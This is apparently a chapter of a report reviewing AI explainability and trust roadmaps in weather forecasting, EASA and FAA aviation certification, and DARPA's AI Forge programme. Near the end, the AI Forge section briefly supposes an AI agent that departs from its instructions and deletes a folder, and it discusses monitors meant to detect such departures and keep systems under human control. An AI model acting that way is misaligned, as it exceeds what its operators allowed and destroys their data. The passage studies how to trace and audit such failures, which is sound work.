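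Reproducibility has improved most in weather forecasting, where researchers share data and scores. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark led by Google, scores models against the same data with the same code. ECMWF has also published the trained parameters of its own model, so other teams can run it and check the results.

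The chapter also called for standards across the whole field, citing the checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced in 2019, and a statistics journal's reproducibility reviews. This goal has been partly met. Many Earth science journals now expect authors to share data and code, but there is still no common rule for how closely a second team's results must match the first's.

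### Uncertainty in weather forecasts

The chapter wanted standard measures of uncertainty and methods that suit Earth data. Weather forecasters already had a good measure for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. It is called the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The *M* forecasts are *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>M</sub>*, and *y* is the observed value. Lower scores are better. The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts are more spread out.

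Suppose the temperature turns out to be 12 °C. Two forecasts of 14 °C have an average error of 2 and no spread, so they score 2. Forecasts of 10 and 14 °C have the same average error but get a credit of 1 for their spread, so they score 1. Forecasts of 2 and 22 °C score worse, at 5, because their average error is 10 and their credit is only 5. The best strategy is to match the spread of the forecasts to the real uncertainty.

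ECMWF used a variant of this score to train the ensemble version of its learned model, which went into operation in July 2025. The network therefore learned to represent uncertainty during training, whereas conformal prediction adds a range to a model that has already been trained.

Other researchers have added uncertainty estimates to hurricane forecasts. McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2024), in *AI2ES*, describe a simple method that works with almost any network that predicts a number. The network gives the shape of a probability curve over all possible wind speeds instead of a single speed. The US National Hurricane Center was testing the method on forecasts of storm strength and track. The same team reviewed six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty and four ways of checking the estimates.

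This short-term goal has been met for weather forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, but not for climate projections, where scientists can't check their ranges against outcomes that haven't happened yet.

### What makes forecasters trust a model

Researchers at AI2ES, the NSF's weather institute, build models and study what professional users think of AI forecasts. In their first interviews, McGovern and colleagues planned to ask weather forecasters how their trust in a model depended on its training data, its past accuracy, who developed it and whether they could question its output.

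In 2024, Cains, Wirz and colleagues published results from interviews with 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service. Each forecaster considered one of two new tools, a model that predicts severe hail or a neural network that predicts the type of storm. The researchers concluded that forecasters come to trust a tool gradually, as they gain experience of it. According to McGovern and colleagues, accuracy statistics and the ability to interact with the output influenced forecasters' judgements. How much of the model's workings they needed to see depended on the situation.

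Sixteen people is a small sample, and what forecasters say in an interview may differ from what they do during a storm. But the finding fits a theory of trust, reviewed by Bostrom and colleagues, in which people who know a system well base their confidence on its past performance, while people who don't know it ask whether those responsible share their values. A forecaster who has compared a model with the real weather for a year is in the first group, and a resident who receives an evacuation order is in the second. A saliency map will probably not help either of them much.

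The research has also made it harder to agree on a definition of trustworthy AI for environmental science, which was one of the goals. Because AI2ES treats trustworthiness as a user's judgement, time pressure and high stakes can change it even when the developers have followed every standard. McGovern and colleagues compare the resulting disagreement between developers and users to the long-standing gap between experts and the public over the risks of nuclear power. On this view, no checklist can certify a model as trustworthy, but government standards need one so that inspectors have something specific to check.

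Bostrom and colleagues brought together 30 specialists in 2022 and found that researchers used "trust" and "trustworthiness" inconsistently and measured them poorly. No definition has gained general acceptance since. The goal is due by September 2027 at the latest and has not yet been met. The companion goal, that all AI researchers in the field follow the accepted standards, can't be met until such standards exist.

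### How learned models entered weather forecasting

Traditional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model does not solve these equations. ECMWF's version, AIFS, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, and repeats this until the forecast covers two weeks.

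AI weather forecasting improved very quickly. In 2023 Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their model, GraphCast, was more accurate than ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. ECMWF began publishing experimental forecasts from its own learned model, AIFS, that October and made the model operational on 25 February 2025. The US weather agency NOAA put its own learned models, which it developed from GraphCast, into operation on 17 December 2025. Both organisations still run their physics-based models.

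Forecasting centres chose these models for their measured skill. Developers first tested them on past years left out of the training data, and the centres then ran them alongside existing systems. Weather forecasts are unusually easy to test because thousands of new observations arrive every day to compare with them. ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* reports that AIFS beat the best physics-based models in some areas, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The first version of NOAA's model also improved forecasts of cyclone tracks at longer range but was worse at predicting cyclone strength. NOAA had found this in testing and reported it when it launched the model.

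Skill scores can be misleading, though. Suppose a storm will bring winds of either 40 or 10 metres per second to a town, with equal probability. A forecast of 25 will be wrong by 15 either way, so its squared error is 225. A forecast of 40 will be either right or wrong by 30, so its average squared error is 450. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore forecast 25, even though neither outcome is 25. Over a whole map, this produces smooth forecasts that score well but understate the strength of storms.

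Meteorologists recognised the problem because they know what weather looks like. ECMWF now compares a forecast's accuracy with its "activity", or how much the predicted weather varies. Two early learned models predicted Cyclone Freddy's position well but made the storm too weak, which ECMWF attributes to the way such models are trained. Comparing the forecasts with a real storm and understanding the training method were enough to find this fault without a saliency map.

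Rare events are a more serious limit. In 2025 Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained the machine-learning model FourCastNet without any strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). The retrained model forecast category 5 storms inaccurately, making them too weak. When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data, the model could still predict some of them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Average skill over ordinary years would not have revealed the difference between these versions. Forecasters have good reason to keep running a physics-based model for floods or storms worse than any on record.

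O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish between knowing that a model passes tests, knowing which inputs go with which outputs, and knowing which component causes a particular behaviour. Climate modellers often have the third kind of knowledge about physics-based models. If such a model produces too little cloud, they can trace the error to the part that forms clouds and fix it. Forecasting centres adopted learned models on the basis of test results. Feature attribution provides the second kind of knowledge, and O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that researchers need to build models with understandable components to get the third.

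### What researchers have found inside the models

One way to test whether a learned model has absorbed any physics is to give it situations that never occurred. In 2024 Hakim and Masanam did this with Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. In one experiment, they added a steady source of heat over the tropics and compared the model's response with what theory predicts. The responses were physically realistic in all four experiments. Because the model could have failed these tests, they are better evidence than a plausible heat map, but they test only its behaviour, not its internal workings.

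In late 2025, MacMillan and Ouellette examined the weather model GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the mixed activity inside a model into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the features corresponded to tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers, sea ice and the seasons. When the researchers changed the cyclone feature, the predicted hurricanes changed in a physically consistent way, which shows that the feature helps cause the forecast.

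Finding a feature that represents cyclones doesn't explain why the model predicts that a particular cyclone will turn north. ECMWF's specialists mostly study the behaviour of learned models rather than their internals. They check how one weather variable affects another and whether forecasts remain good if a satellite fails. ECMWF reports that the results hold up when some observations are missing.

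The chapter's ten-year goal was for most AI methods to be explainable or interpretable. It isn't due until 2031 or 2032, but weather forecasting has moved away from it, because the models that matter most are large neural networks that nobody can follow by inspection. Two of the world's leading forecasting centres had already deployed such models when EGU's *Building Trust in Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Science*, the description of a 2026 conference session, still listed operational deployment among the things that opaque models make difficult.

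### Who asks for explanations, and who pays

Few geoscientists use explanation methods. In 2025 Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning specialist at ECMWF, and colleagues published a study of the subject in *Nature Geoscience*. According to ECMWF's summary, 25.5 per cent of research papers mentioned AI and 6.1 per cent mentioned explainable AI. If both figures refer to the same set of papers, explanation came up about a quarter as often as AI. The share that applied an explanation method is probably lower, since a paper can mention the subject without using one.

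The reasons were mostly practical. Many geoscientists told the researchers that they valued explanation but lacked the time and resources for it. Those working on natural hazards and surveying prioritized it only when a customer or funding agency required it. Dramsch and colleagues therefore want funders and reviewers to ask about explanation when they assess projects and papers.

The Energy Department was in a position to do this, but its priorities changed. Its next major AI plan, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, appeared in 2023 and covered six uses of AI:

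- fast substitutes for simulations
- large foundation models for science
- the design of new materials and molecules
- the control of complex engineered systems
- robotic laboratories
- programming

The first of these continues the workshop's idea of using AI in place of expensive simulations. Explanation was not one of the six.

In its 2026 budget request, the White House proposed to cut the department's Biological and Environmental Research programme, one of the workshop's two sponsors, by more than half. Congress gave the department's science office as a whole considerably more than the White House had requested. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a large programme of AI for science led by the department. The order's six priority fields included nuclear energy, biotechnology and quantum science, but not Earth system science.

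Lack of money explains only some of the unmet goals. The chapter called for "sustained investment" in linked data facilities, shared computing and better sensors for neglected places. Engineers know how to build these, so progress depends mainly on funding. According to E3SM, the workshop's overall roadmap also scheduled AI research centres within five years, which would need their own budget.

Some of the other goals could not be met with more money alone. Nobody knows how to guarantee an uncertainty range for a climate that has not yet occurred, or how to judge every kind of explanation with one framework. The lack of a definition of trustworthy AI results instead from a disagreement about whether trustworthiness belongs to the system or to the user's judgement.

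A clear test and wealthy sponsors greatly helped learned weather models. Google, Huawei and Nvidia paid for much of the early work, and public forecasting centres could measure the benefit within days. Research on explanation had neither a clear test nor a wealthy sponsor. The U.S. Department of Energy's chapter had recommended that funding agencies require ethical and responsible development in every call for AI proposals. Agencies could easily add a similar requirement for explanation, but they would still have to decide what counts as a good explanation.

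## Europe's aviation regulator: explainability as a condition of approval

EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency, can require explanations because a new aircraft design needs its approval before entering service in the EU. The Energy Department's researchers could only recommend that funders ask for them. EASA set up an AI task force in October 2018. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the agency received its first formal applications to certify AI-based systems in 2019.

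These applications didn't fit the usual approval process. Developers of aviation software write down what the software must do and then show which part of the program meets each requirement. But no engineer can point to the numbers inside a neural network that meet a particular requirement. EASA (2020) set out a plan for closing this gap in its first AI roadmap and updated it in *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023).

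### Levels of AI and their forecast dates

Both roadmaps sort AI applications into three levels, from assisting a person to acting alone. The 2023 version divides Level 2 into cooperation, where the system carries out tasks assigned in advance, and collaboration, where the person and the system share a goal and can redivide the work as the situation changes. It divides Level 3 by whether a person can override the system. The examples below come from EASA's 2024 concept paper, which also describes how much explanation the user needs at each level.

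| Level | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Display that points out nearby aircraft | No more than existing rules require |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | Assistant that recommends where to divert | Enough to make the decision |
| 2A: cooperation | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what the system decides and does |
| 2B: collaboration | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss options and agree on a plan |
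| 3A: supervised automation | Several drones with one person in charge | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B: full autonomy | Aircraft that flies itself | None, as there is no user |

Engineers and investigators need explanations at every level, including 3B.

The expected approval dates for each level were industry forecasts. In 2020, industry expected the first approvals in 2025, single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous airliners in 2035. The 2023 roadmap kept 2025 for Level 1, but moved single-pilot airliners to about 2035 and delayed autonomous ones by at least 15 years, to 2050 or later.

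EASA stresses that 2035 is a prediction, not a formal target. It also credits the early optimism with pushing it to write guidance in time for the first applicants. Single-pilot flying has since met a further obstacle. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, researchers could not show that having one pilot at the controls during cruise is as safe as having two.

### How explainability became two separate requirements

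In its 2020 roadmap, EASA listed explainability as one of four building blocks of trustworthy AI. It gave the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs fairly accurately, but did so by detecting snow in the background. Engineers could discover this by examining which features the classifier used. EASA named DARPA's programme among the most relevant research on explainability.

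The 2023 roadmap split explainability between two blocks, placing explanations for engineers and investigators under AI assurance and explanations for pilots and other users under human factors.

AI assurance also includes "learning assurance", EASA's replacement for tracing each requirement to a piece of code. Developers have to show that their data are correct and cover the conditions in which the system will work. They then have to test the trained model on separate data and check that it still behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. EASA considers explanation impractical without this evidence, so an explanation cannot make up for poor testing.

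### Who needs an explanation, and when

The 2024 concept paper contains 19 explainability objectives for applicants, which cover three main groups of people:

| Audience | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and certification staff | How inputs lead to outputs, and whether the model has hidden biases or unintended behaviour | During development |
| Accident investigators | Records of inputs, outputs and the crew's interaction with the system | Afterwards, from a recorder that survives a crash |
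| Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers | A clear reason that helps them judge whether the output is appropriate | Before, during or after the system acts |

The right moment to give users an explanation depends on the situation. A system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should alert the crew before doing so, because the change affects the aircraft's performance and could startle them. In an emergency, an explanation may have to wait until the danger is over. Some of the explaining happens in training, before the flight, since pilots who know how a system works can often interpret its actions for themselves.

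EASA wants the amount of detail in an explanation to depend on the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and the user's trust in the system. It reasons that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those with less trust may ask for more. That may be what people want, but trust is a questionable criterion because pilots who trust a faulty system too much most need a reason to doubt it. EASA does accept that some useful explanations, such as a warning that the system has malfunctioned, will not raise trust.

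Several of the objectives require the system to indicate how confident it is in each output and to detect when conditions are outside those it was designed for. If a runway detector was trained only on daytime images, a warning that it is receiving night images may help a pilot more than a map of the pixels it used. The warning is also easier to test, because engineers can feed the detector night images and see whether the warning appears.

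### An example: where to divert

EASA's diversion assistant shows how the objectives would work in practice. Suppose fog closes an airliner's destination. Airport A is 15 minutes away and airport B is 25 minutes away, and the assistant recommends B. Following the kinds of content that EASA suggests, its explanation might include:

- **Goal:** land safely with the required fuel reserve.
- **Circumstances:** a crosswind of 32 knots at A, where the limit for this aircraft on a wet runway is 25.
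- **Reasoning:** the crosswind counted most heavily against A.
- **Trade-off:** flying to B uses ten more minutes of fuel but still leaves enough in reserve.
- **Sources:** airport forecasts issued 20 minutes ago.

At Level 1B the crew make the decision, so they need the explanation before they change course. The screen could first show only "Crosswind at A above limit" and give the rest on request. The crew could then compare the wind figure with their own weather report.

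They could not check whether the crosswind was the real reason. Perhaps the airline has a base at B and usually diverted flights there, and the network learned to copy those diversions. The explanation would then describe the weather correctly but give the wrong reason for the recommendation. On another day, the assistant might recommend B when B had the dangerous wind.

A developer could test for this before approval by running the same case with a crosswind of only 5 knots at A. If the assistant still recommended B, the crosswind could not have been the deciding factor. The developer could repeat the test on thousands of cases and count how often the stated reason was correct.

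EASA does not ask for this test or any other. Its objective on validity is a single sentence telling the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, and the concept paper doesn't suggest how to show this. For methods, it refers to a study with the Swiss company Daedalean that includes saliency maps and local approximations. Methods of this kind have given conflicting answers in climate science. EASA describes the listed methods as illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge. For now, its guidance covers the form and timing of explanations in detail but contains very little on how to tell whether they are true.

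### Trials with industry

EASA developed its guidance partly through joint projects with companies, in which it advises on an early design and learns about the technology in return. One of these companies, Daedalean, worked on a system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to the runway. The second of its two studies with EASA took ten months and ended in 2021. AIN (2021) reports that EASA used the findings from both studies in its proposed guidance for Level 1.

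Boeing worked with EASA on a system that taxis an aircraft automatically. In slides on carrying out the roadmap, EASA (2021) also lists coordination with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation. The 2024 concept paper adds examples from air traffic control, such as predicting how fast aircraft will climb and descend, and from maintenance, such as finding damage in X-ray images. These projects helped EASA see whether developers could follow its objectives. However, each applied only part of the guidance, and none amounts to an approval.

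It is unclear whether the first Level 1 approvals arrived in 2025 as forecast. EASA wrote in 2023 that certification projects were already using its guidance through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design when the general rules don't fit. But it named no approved system when it announced new rules in 2025 and new guidance in 2026. EASA had declined to identify the first applicants in 2020, so an approval could have attracted little attention.

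### From guidance to rules

In 2023 EASA planned to write its rules in two steps, first a common set of AI requirements for all of aviation and then changes to the rules for each field, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. It published the first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers AI assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2) and was open for comment for three months, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the common requirements in each field.

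EASA released draft guidance on Level 3 in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules.

| Goal | Date set in 2020 | Date set in 2023 | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guidance for Level 1 | 2021 | – | Published December 2021 | Met |
| First guidance for Level 2 | 2022 | 2023 | Draft February 2023, published March 2024 | Met late |
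| First guidance for Level 3 | 2024 | 2025 | Draft June 2026 | Late |
| Final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | 2026 | Rules proposed November 2025 | Partly met |
| Final guidance for Level 3 | 2028 | 2028 | – | Open |
| First approvals (forecast) | 2025 | 2025 | No approved system named | Unconfirmed |
| Single-pilot airliners (forecast) | 2030 | 2035 | – | Open |
| Autonomous airliners (forecast) | 2035 | 2050 or later | – | Open |

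EASA has kept closer to its schedule than most of the research roadmaps, with delays of one to two years. Its task was easier in one respect, because an agency can publish guidance on explanations before anyone knows how to verify them. The table shows progress in writing rules, but the scientific problem behind the validity objective remains unsolved.

### Whether testing could be enough

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives explanation a much smaller role. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, accepts that nobody can trace a neural network's internal numbers back to its requirements. The roadmap relies mainly on extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by tests of the whole system and the aircraft, and monitoring in service.

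The FAA is also working with NASA on a way to organise the evidence. In this approach, the developer argues that the requirements describe what people want the system to do, that the system meets them, and that anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers the last point the largest challenge. It lists explanation only as a research topic, though it does not call it unnecessary. It also proposes an industry standard for validating some learned systems as black boxes.

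The case for relying on tests is that safety depends on what a system does. An explanation may be wrong, and a persuasive one may lead a pilot to accept bad advice. Tests can also expose a bad shortcut without an explanation. For example, a wolf detector that relies on snow in the background will fail when engineers test it on photos of dogs in snow.

Explanations of which features a network uses can suggest tests that engineers would otherwise miss, such as testing an image classifier on dogs in snow. They could also help pilots, who can't tell from good average results whether a particular recommendation is one of the bad ones.

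Testing has a numerical limit too. Regulators usually require that a failure that could destroy an airliner occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need this probability to be at most 0.05, which gives

$$T\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

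To show through black-box testing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, testers need three billion hours without a failure, which would take one system about 340,000 years. For a less serious failure, allowed once in 100,000 hours, they need 300,000 hours, which 100 systems could complete in about four months. Simulators can run faster than real time, but their hours count only if the simulated conditions match real ones. Black-box testing therefore suits the FAA's plan to begin with low-risk uses, but it can't by itself justify approving a network whose failure would cause a crash.

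Explanations don't solve this problem either, because a saliency map doesn't give a failure rate. Both agencies are therefore interested in adding a monitor that checks the network's output and switches to a conventional backup if necessary. Suppose a network gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one dangerous output in 100,000. On average, one dangerous output would then get through every billion hours. To rely on that figure, engineers must show that the monitor catches even the rare cases that the network gets wrong.

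The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the main system. One answer is that the backup may be less capable. For example, it might abandon a landing and climb away, which is safe but doesn't get the passengers to their destination.

The agencies disagree more sharply about how pilots should think of AI. At Level 2B, EASA expects users to need explanations to negotiate with the system and agree on a plan. The FAA says pilots must understand that AI is not another human "with whom they can reason or negotiate". It argues that treating AI like a person makes it less clear who is responsible and leads pilots to expect the kinds of mistakes a human would make. It would rather teach pilots how the system operates and fails, as with other automation, and it deliberately avoids writing about "trust in AI".

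The FAA's approach works best for a component such as a runway detector, because testers can compare its output with the runway's actual position. EASA's works better for a diversion assistant, where there may be no single right answer and the crew must judge each recommendation. The FAA's warning still applies there. A pilot can use a stated reason to check a recommendation without treating the assistant as a colleague, but that would be harder with a conversational "virtual co-pilot".

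The FAA's roadmap has dates for its preparatory work but not for its most important results, the industry standards and formal advice that applicants would rely on, so nobody can say whether those are late. The FAA planned to assess black-box testing by the end of 2025 and to publish its first position papers on particular uses by March 2026. It thought internationally agreed methods for high-risk systems might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029).

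Both agencies want to agree on common methods. Until they do, a manufacturer that wants to sell the same aircraft in Europe and the United States will have to satisfy both, and may have to build in explanations for EASA even if the FAA would accept the system without them.

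## From US national strategy to the AI Forge programme, 2016 to 2026

The FAA's roadmap covers one industry, while the White House has a plan for all federally funded AI research. Its National Science and Technology Council published the first version in October 2016 and updated it in 2019 and 2023. All three versions include explanation and trust among their aims, but none sets a date for achieving either. A separate White House document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, led to AI Forge, a programme that has funding for research on understanding AI and updates its agenda every six months.

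### Three national plans without deadlines

The fourth of the 2016 plan's seven strategies, on safety and security, covered explanation, trust, testing and defence against attack. The council assumed the same trade-off between accuracy and explainability as DARPA, which had invited proposals for its Explainable AI programme two months earlier. The council gave the example of a doctor who needs reasons to justify a diagnosis, and concluded that researchers must develop systems that can explain their results to users. To build trust, it wanted designers to make accurate, reliable systems with informative displays, and operators to learn the systems' limits.

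The plan's sixth strategy called for standards and benchmarks for AI in general, but the council proposed no measure for explanations. A hospital could not have used the plan to decide whether a system's explanations were good enough. The council also left agencies to set their own research agendas, so no agency was accountable for the result.

The 2019 update added a strategy on partnerships with industry and gave much more weight to trustworthy AI, without defining it. Bostrom and colleagues find four kinds of factor in the plan: design (such as reliability), ethics (such as fairness), output (such as explainability) and performance (such as accuracy). Researchers can use this list to choose topics, but not to decide whether a system is trustworthy. Suppose one system for detecting benefit fraud is right in 95 per cent of cases but gives no reasons, while another is right in 90 per cent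 and always gives a reason. The council offered no rule for choosing between the more accurate system and the more explainable one. The lack of a definition did not delay funding for projects such as the NSF's weather institute.

Four months before the 2023 update, NIST published seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which gave agencies an official description of it. In the update, the council added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration, but still set no deadline or pass mark for explanation.

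The National AI Initiative Act, in force since January 2021, requires a plan with goals, priorities and metrics, updated at least every three years. But the metrics are for judging how agencies carry out their work, and an agency can count grants and papers without finding out whether people understand AI any better.

### The Action Plan and the next national plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan calls for interpretability because developers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and so hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Between 2016 and 2025, the typical user changed from a doctor who needed reasons for a decision already made to someone closer to a military commander who needs to know beforehand what a system will do.

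The plan recommends that DARPA lead a technology programme with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee briefing for a hearing, describes the programme's three subjects as understanding how AI systems work, keeping them under human control, and making them withstand attack. The recommendation became AI Forge.

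The White House also wanted the three subjects to be priorities in the next national research plan, on which the NSF had invited comments in April 2025. In its January 2026 briefing, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee still described the update as a recommendation and mentioned no step towards it other than the NSF's invitation. The Act's three-year limit ran out in May 2026. A month later, the AI Forge agenda cited the Action Plan as its basis and mentioned no research plan newer than the 2023 one, which is therefore the latest known version as of June 2026.

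The Action Plan may also change the official meaning of "trustworthy". It recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The framework lists fairness as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so the revision could directly affect how it treats fairness.

### Who chose the challenges

DARPA leads AI Forge, with the NSF as co-leader. The two agencies and CAISI drew up the programme's research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, after a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies, which the agenda doesn't name, took part, along with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The agenda came out on 1 June 2026 and lists 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness.

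Universities will do the research, but DARPA does not list them among the workshop's participants. In CRA's roadmap and the Energy Department's workshop, by contrast, researchers told funders what to pay for. Starting with users helps because intelligence agencies know which failures worry them, but users may ask for things nobody knows how to make, and academic researchers were not there to point this out.

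The argument for public money is that companies neglect problems with no quick commercial payoff. Marge (2026), the DARPA official who manages the programme, adds in the talk *Frontier AI for National Security* that companies have the computing power but a narrow focus, while universities have broad interests but little computing power. Marge writes in the slides that the market "will not solve this organically". This argument is convincing for a problem such as stopping an AI agent from carrying information between classification levels, which few commercial customers have. It is weaker for finding out why an agent failed after a long series of steps, because every company that sells agents has a reason to want the answer.

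DARPA uses "interpretability" broadly to mean making the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people, which includes most of what other roadmaps call explainable AI. Its overall aim is "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that people can use in their jobs. DARPA wants researchers to measure this with rigorous benchmarks based on real missions, but the agenda doesn't supply them. It describes success for each of the five interpretability challenges in words, without a pass mark or deadline.

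### Causal methods that predict behaviour

Many current methods show only that some feature of the input mattered to a decision. DARPA's first challenge is to find out which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, how they behave under stress, and how they change while the system is in use. Success means operators can accurately predict, explain and audit the model's behaviour. Scientists might also use the resulting tools to extract new ideas from models trained on scientific data.

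This comes closest to a test, since anyone can check a prediction. But "accurately" has to be defined by a number, and the obvious one, the share of predictions that are correct, is misleading. If a model identifies vehicles in drone video correctly 90 per cent of the time, someone who knows nothing about how it works can predict that it will always be right, and be correct in 90 per cent of cases.

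It would be better to ask operators to mark in advance the videos that the model will get wrong. If the model fails on 100 of 1,000 videos, and the operators mark 120, including 80 of the failures, they have found 80 per cent of the failures, with 40 false alarms. A commander could decide whether that is good enough. The videos would also have to include unusual conditions, because a mechanism that explains the model's behaviour in clear weather may not explain it in smoke.

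### Tracing long-run failures from outside

The second challenge concerns failures that appear only after many steps, when the investigator cannot see inside the model. DARPA wants tools that monitor a system continuously, detect important failures and keep records that others can verify. Success would mean an "empirical" and "testable" account of the cause, so that operators can assign responsibility and prevent a repeat.

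An AI agent managing supplies for a base might read a figure for crates as a figure for single items at step 3, and the warehouse might run out of fuel filters at step 40. An investigator could restart the agent from step 3 with the figure corrected. Because agents vary from run to run, the investigator would have to do this many times. If the warehouse runs out of filters in 60 of 100 runs with the original mistake and in 12 of 100 without it, the mistake is probably a major cause.

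This method works less well when a failure has two causes. If the agent also used an outdated stock list at step 20, and either mistake was enough to empty the warehouse, correcting only one would change very little. The investigator would have to correct combinations of steps. At 100 runs per test, testing each of 40 steps takes 4,000 runs, but testing every pair takes 78,000. The investigator also needs a realistic simulation, since nobody can rerun a real operation. The agenda gives no figure for how often the tools should find the true cause or how much computing they may use.

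### Automated explanations with checks

Experts currently have to study each model separately, and there are too many models for that. In the third challenge, DARPA wants software that produces explanations automatically, suits them to each user's job, and handles text, images, sound and other sensor data. DARPA's managers had judged adapting explanations to their audience to be well beyond the state of the art in 2021.

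The agenda requires continuous checking because the main danger is that the software will write fluent but untrue explanations and lead people to trust the system too much. This is an improvement on a plan that asks only for explanations.

This is difficult because the checker also has to be automatic. If the software writes 10,000 explanations a day and 5 per cent are wrong, a checker that catches nine out of ten errors misses 50 a day. A checker that is a similar model with similar blind spots may catch only half and miss 250. Testing the checker would require cases where researchers already know the correct explanation, like the artificial climate data that Mamalakis and colleagues built. The agenda calls for "verifiable" explanations but doesn't specify what a developer should verify them against.

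### Agents

The fourth challenge is to explain why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions, during which it sets itself intermediate goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. For this challenge, researchers may look inside the system as well as at its behaviour. DARPA suggests behavioural "fingerprints" for common types of failure, and methods that link odd behaviour to part of the agent's training. Success means that operators can "fully trace, audit, and understand" the agent's decisions.

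Taken literally, "fully" makes the goal unreachable for any system built on a large neural network. The same challenge includes a more modest requirement that is easier to test. When a monitor detects that an agent has departed from its instructions, the tools should produce testable hypotheses about the cause. For example, one hypothesis might be that an agent deleted a folder because an old note in its memory described the folder as temporary. An engineer could test this by removing the note and running the agent again. The share of hypotheses that prove correct would be a simple score, but the agenda doesn't specify one.

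Oregon State's game-playing agent could show users its search tree, but an agent built on a language model may not have one. Such an agent can write out a plan, but that plan may not determine its actions.

### Science that people cannot judge

The last interpretability challenge is to evaluate AI systems that do research, including those that know more than human experts. DARPA distinguishes results that someone can verify, such as code, proofs and experiments, from explanations and judgements, which are harder to score. Success would be a "traceable" package of evidence that identifies errors and makes the result reliable enough for other scientists to build on.

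Proof-checking software can already confirm every step of a formal mathematical proof, even if no person understands the idea behind it. This shows that the challenge is only partly about interpretability.

In other fields, a test may take years. If an AI system proposes a cause for a disease, the decisive experiment might need a long clinical trial. Until such a trial is finished, scientists have to depend on reviewers, some of which will be AI systems. DARPA wants ways to test whether those reviewers are reliable. Researchers could insert known errors into scientific papers and count how many a reviewer finds, but errors that people invent may be much easier to spot than errors made by a system more capable than they are. Results should also be "trustworthy" under the agenda, which, like the national plan of 2019, does not define the word.

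The control challenges involve keeping AI systems within the limits people set and correcting systems that exceed them, while the robustness challenges involve keeping systems reliable under deliberate attack.

### Funding and the first round of projects

DARPA's 2016 programme specified the months in which its milestones were due. AI Forge sets deadlines for projects instead of goals. A winning university team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the programme's governing council. The council also chooses the projects, so in practice it will decide what counts as success.

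DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), gave universities three weeks to describe what they could offer. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and says they validate an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The responses show that universities want access to money, computing power and advanced models, but not that anyone has a promising solution, since this was a request for information and not a competition.

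The published funding figures are for individual projects. DARPA's request to universities mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with several awards a year. According to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the contractor that runs the programme's website, the first round had a limit of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads, with computing on top. Five projects at the limit would cost $7.5 million before computing.

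A team in DARPA's earlier programme could expect a similar sum each year for four years, and had more than 12 months to demonstrate its first system. An AI Forge team has enough time to build a tool and test it on known failures, but probably not enough for repeated user studies in which researchers use what they learn from one group to improve the explanation for the next.

GovSignals sets out the other conditions:

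- Each university may submit one five-page proposal per round, on one challenge.
- Only US universities and military academies can apply. The national laboratories, whose researchers helped write the Energy Department's 2022 goals, cannot take part.
- A project's leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. A professor on a temporary work visa can be a technical lead but not the principal investigator.
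- Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so other researchers can use them.

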